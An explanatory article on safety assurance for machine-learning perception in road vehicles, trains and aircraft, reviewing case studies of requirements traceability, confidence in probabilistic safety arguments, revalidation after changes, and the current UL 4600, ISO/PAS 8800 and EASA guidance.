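*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the road-vehicle standard for AI to the same example. BSI published the paper to show what documents each phase produces. The data are about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Because the vehicle will drive in the UK, the developers remove signs that do not exist there. They also argue that the camera used to take the images is similar enough to the one on the vehicle.

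The detector has to reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and how closely the predicted boxes match the real ones. The selected model reached it up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. Engineers would have to convert that level into a visibility in metres to use it as a limit in the operational design domain. Hawkins notes that verification may lead developers to renegotiate the requirements so that the vehicle only has to operate up to a certain level of fog.

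A detector's average precision does not guarantee that it meets the safety requirement. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, but the requirement is to detect signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins says that developers have to justify the threshold, but the example only describes how they would check the position error. The example also starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles without stating that number.

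Developers also need samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damage. The listed levels give up to 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 if each of the 43 classes needs samples of every combination, which is more than the number of images. There were too few images with heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that artificial rain causes the same errors as real rain.

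The wording of a requirement also matters. In the version by Paterson and colleagues, the detector may report a non-existent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames. In the BSI version, it shall not do so "with a probability > 99% per frame". Taken literally, this would allow false signs in 98% of frames.

### From lane departures to model accuracy

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces numerical requirements from the vehicle down to the model. The system in the case study uses a camera to keep a car centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s.

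| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leave the safe part of the lane with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | An error of more than 0.66 m in the car's sideways position may last longer than 143 frames with a probability of at most 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Estimate missing lane markings from earlier frames for at most 0.94 s |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

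Each requirement also has a set of conditions under which it applies, called a partial operational domain. Together, these sets must cover everything in the vehicle's domain that affects the model.

The accuracy requirement is the weakest step in the chain. Shahbeigi and colleagues allow a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ that errors last for 143 frames, and assume that an error becomes 5% more likely with each frame. From this, they calculate a maximum error rate of 2.7%, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then set the requirement at 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They justify the lower value by citing validation results and protective measures elsewhere in the system, but give no figures for either.

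The published 2.7% comes from multiplying 143 values that start at 0.027 and increase by 5% per frame. From the 76th frame on, these values exceed 1, so they cannot be probabilities. If they are capped at 1, an accuracy of about 0.76 is enough. With growth of 10% per frame, the required accuracy would be about 0.86, so the result depends on a growth factor for which the study presents no measurements. The 79.8% limit for frames without a detected marking matches a different assumption, that frames are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

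The position requirement also needs correcting. It limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but squared errors are in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, more than the 0.66 m allowed for the car's position.

Readers can find these problems because Shahbeigi and colleagues published the figures for each step. The stop-sign example cannot be checked in this way.

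### Arguments for trains and for Apollo

Thomas and Conrad (2025) explain in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* why developers cannot simply reuse the argument for conventional railway software. They draw on three problems that Dmitriev and colleagues identified in aviation: developers cannot trace a trained weight to a requirement, measure test coverage in the usual way, or review a network by reading it. Coverage is normally the share of a program's code that the tests execute. A network's code has so few branches that processing a single random image can execute most of it, and high coverage is therefore little evidence of how the network behaves.

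Their remedy is to write requirements and tests for each micro-ODD. This helps trace requirements and plan tests, but there is still no accepted substitute for code coverage. They expect a single learned component to reach only a low level of safety integrity. For higher levels, they recommend additional measures such as conventional detectors, monitors and comparison with maps.

The top claim is also unsettled for trains. Thomas and Conrad report that a simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours would lead to a strict target for perception. But a 2024 accident analysis found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. Thomas and Conrad's paper surveys the discussion and does not build or test a complete safety case.

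Much of such an argument may be missing for existing software. *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving* assessed version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system, for use on 3.4 km of the Dutch A270 highway. The detailed results are in *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022). The assessors derived 58 safety requirements from a hazard analysis and found that the design met 38 of them, but failed most of those specific to machine learning. They did not measure how often perception fails, so even the requirements that were met do not provide an error rate for a claim like sub-claim 1.

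### Whether every step needs a probability

Salay and colleagues take a "deductive and formal approach" to linking the levels of a safety case. The best reason to use probabilities throughout is that the calculation shows what the top claim depends on. In the stopped-car case, it showed that most of the bound came from having too few crowded test frames. Calling detection in crowded scenes "adequate" would have hidden this. Reviewers can also disagree indefinitely about whether something is adequate, whereas a numerical claim can turn out to be false.

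Critics reply that a precise figure can hide doubt about the assumptions behind it. The confidence level of the stopped-car bound accounts only for the limited sample size, not for doubt about the independence assumption. Without that assumption, the bound could be 700 times higher. Bloomfield and colleagues call the method for combining these two kinds of doubt a "calculus of confidence" and consider it a research topic. They expect that in many situations experts will address each doubt until it no longer seems significant to them, without assigning it a probability.

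Process evidence can also reveal errors that test statistics, including confidence bounds, cannot. If the training data included images from the verification set, the detector might pass every test and still fail on new images. Records of who had access to the data might reveal this error.

Supporters of calculation can answer by including the doubt as a probability. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that misses are independent in the stopped-car case. The bound per approach is then

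0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.070 = 0.0036

or 36 times the published bound. Almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt. With a doubt of 1%, the bound would be 0.0008, and with 20% it would be 0.014. There are no data from which to choose among these values, so the result mostly reflects the assessor's opinion.

Expert judgement and good records cannot replace a measured rate. A team can follow all six stages of AMLAS carefully and still produce a detector that misses 1% of people, far more than the 0.06% allowed in the depot.

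The sensible approach is to calculate wherever there are data, then repeat the calculation with each doubtful assumption removed. If the top claim still holds without an assumption, doubt about that assumption matters little. If the claim fails, as it does for the stopped car, developers need evidence about the assumption, such as measurements of how long misses last. Thomas and Conrad similarly recommend tracking uncertainty throughout the safety case and using it to choose the next tests or design changes.

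### What to re-establish after a change

An assurance case applies to a particular version of the system in particular conditions. The table shows how a change affects the depot argument.

| Change | What developers have to re-establish | What usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Miss rate, monitor performance, any claimed independence from other detectors, and operation on the vehicle's computer | Hazard, tolerable rate and encounter rate |
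| New sensor | The same, plus the component's conditions and the relevance of existing data | Hazard, tolerable rate and encounter rate |
| New region | Conditions, encounter rate, time outside the conditions and whether the tests are representative | Test results for conditions that both regions share |
| Incident | The hazard list and every claim or assumption that the cause contradicts | Depends on the cause |

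Retraining may also require changing the conditions if the new version performs worse in some of them. A new region may need a different tolerable rate, for example if the depot there is open to the public.

Field data can refute an assumption even if nobody has changed the system. Over 10,000 operating hours, the depot's locomotives should encounter about 100 people. If they encounter 150, the assumed rate is almost certainly too low, because the probability of 150 or more encounters would be less than one in 100,000 if the assumed rate were correct. The detector is as good as before, but at the higher rate the first two sub-claims allow 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ hazards per hour, so they no longer support the top claim.

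Now suppose there are 100 encounters as expected, but the detector misses one person. Together with the tests, that makes one miss in 5,100 encounters, and the 95% upper bound rises to about 0.09%, above the limit of 0.06%. The developers have to find out why the detector missed the person before they collect more encounters to lower the bound. Shahbeigi and colleagues hold that any failure developers can reproduce during validation invalidates earlier assumptions and requires them to repeat the safety process.

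A lack of reported misses is weaker evidence than it seems. If the detector misses someone who then steps off the track, the miss may go unrecorded. Operators therefore need a second source, such as a fixed camera in the depot, to count encounters and misses.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component during operation, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the safety requirements are still suitable. In their example, a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer could, in use, classify tissue correctly but mark too little of it on the map shown to the doctor. Measuring classification accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. The original hazard analysis had not included it, so the developers had to revise the analysis.

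### Current versions of the standards

The third and newest edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard requires a safety case and provides lists of points to consider. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), these lists are not exhaustive, and design teams should add whatever matters for their product and its operational design domain. The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so completing the lists does not prove that a detector is safe.

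According to Hawkins's summary, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (first edition, 2024), requires developers to link each AI safety requirement to its origin and justify why the requirements are sufficient. They must also examine differences between the development computer and the one in the vehicle. If the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. The dataset process must account for weaknesses that appear after deployment.

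ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and is preparing a series of full standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain the general requirements. In June 2026, ISO began work on a technical report that applies the current document to automotive examples.

EASA (2026) lists the second issue of its aviation guidance, from March 2024, and the proposed third issue. EASA expects evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", with a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The evidence must also cover data quality, robustness, software version control and monitoring in service. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect incidents, unexpected behaviour and changes in the data after deployment.

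NPA 2025-07, a separate proposal from November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In September 2026, EASA still described both NPA 2025-07 and the third issue of the guidance as proposals. An applicant can use them to prepare an assurance case, but the details will probably change.
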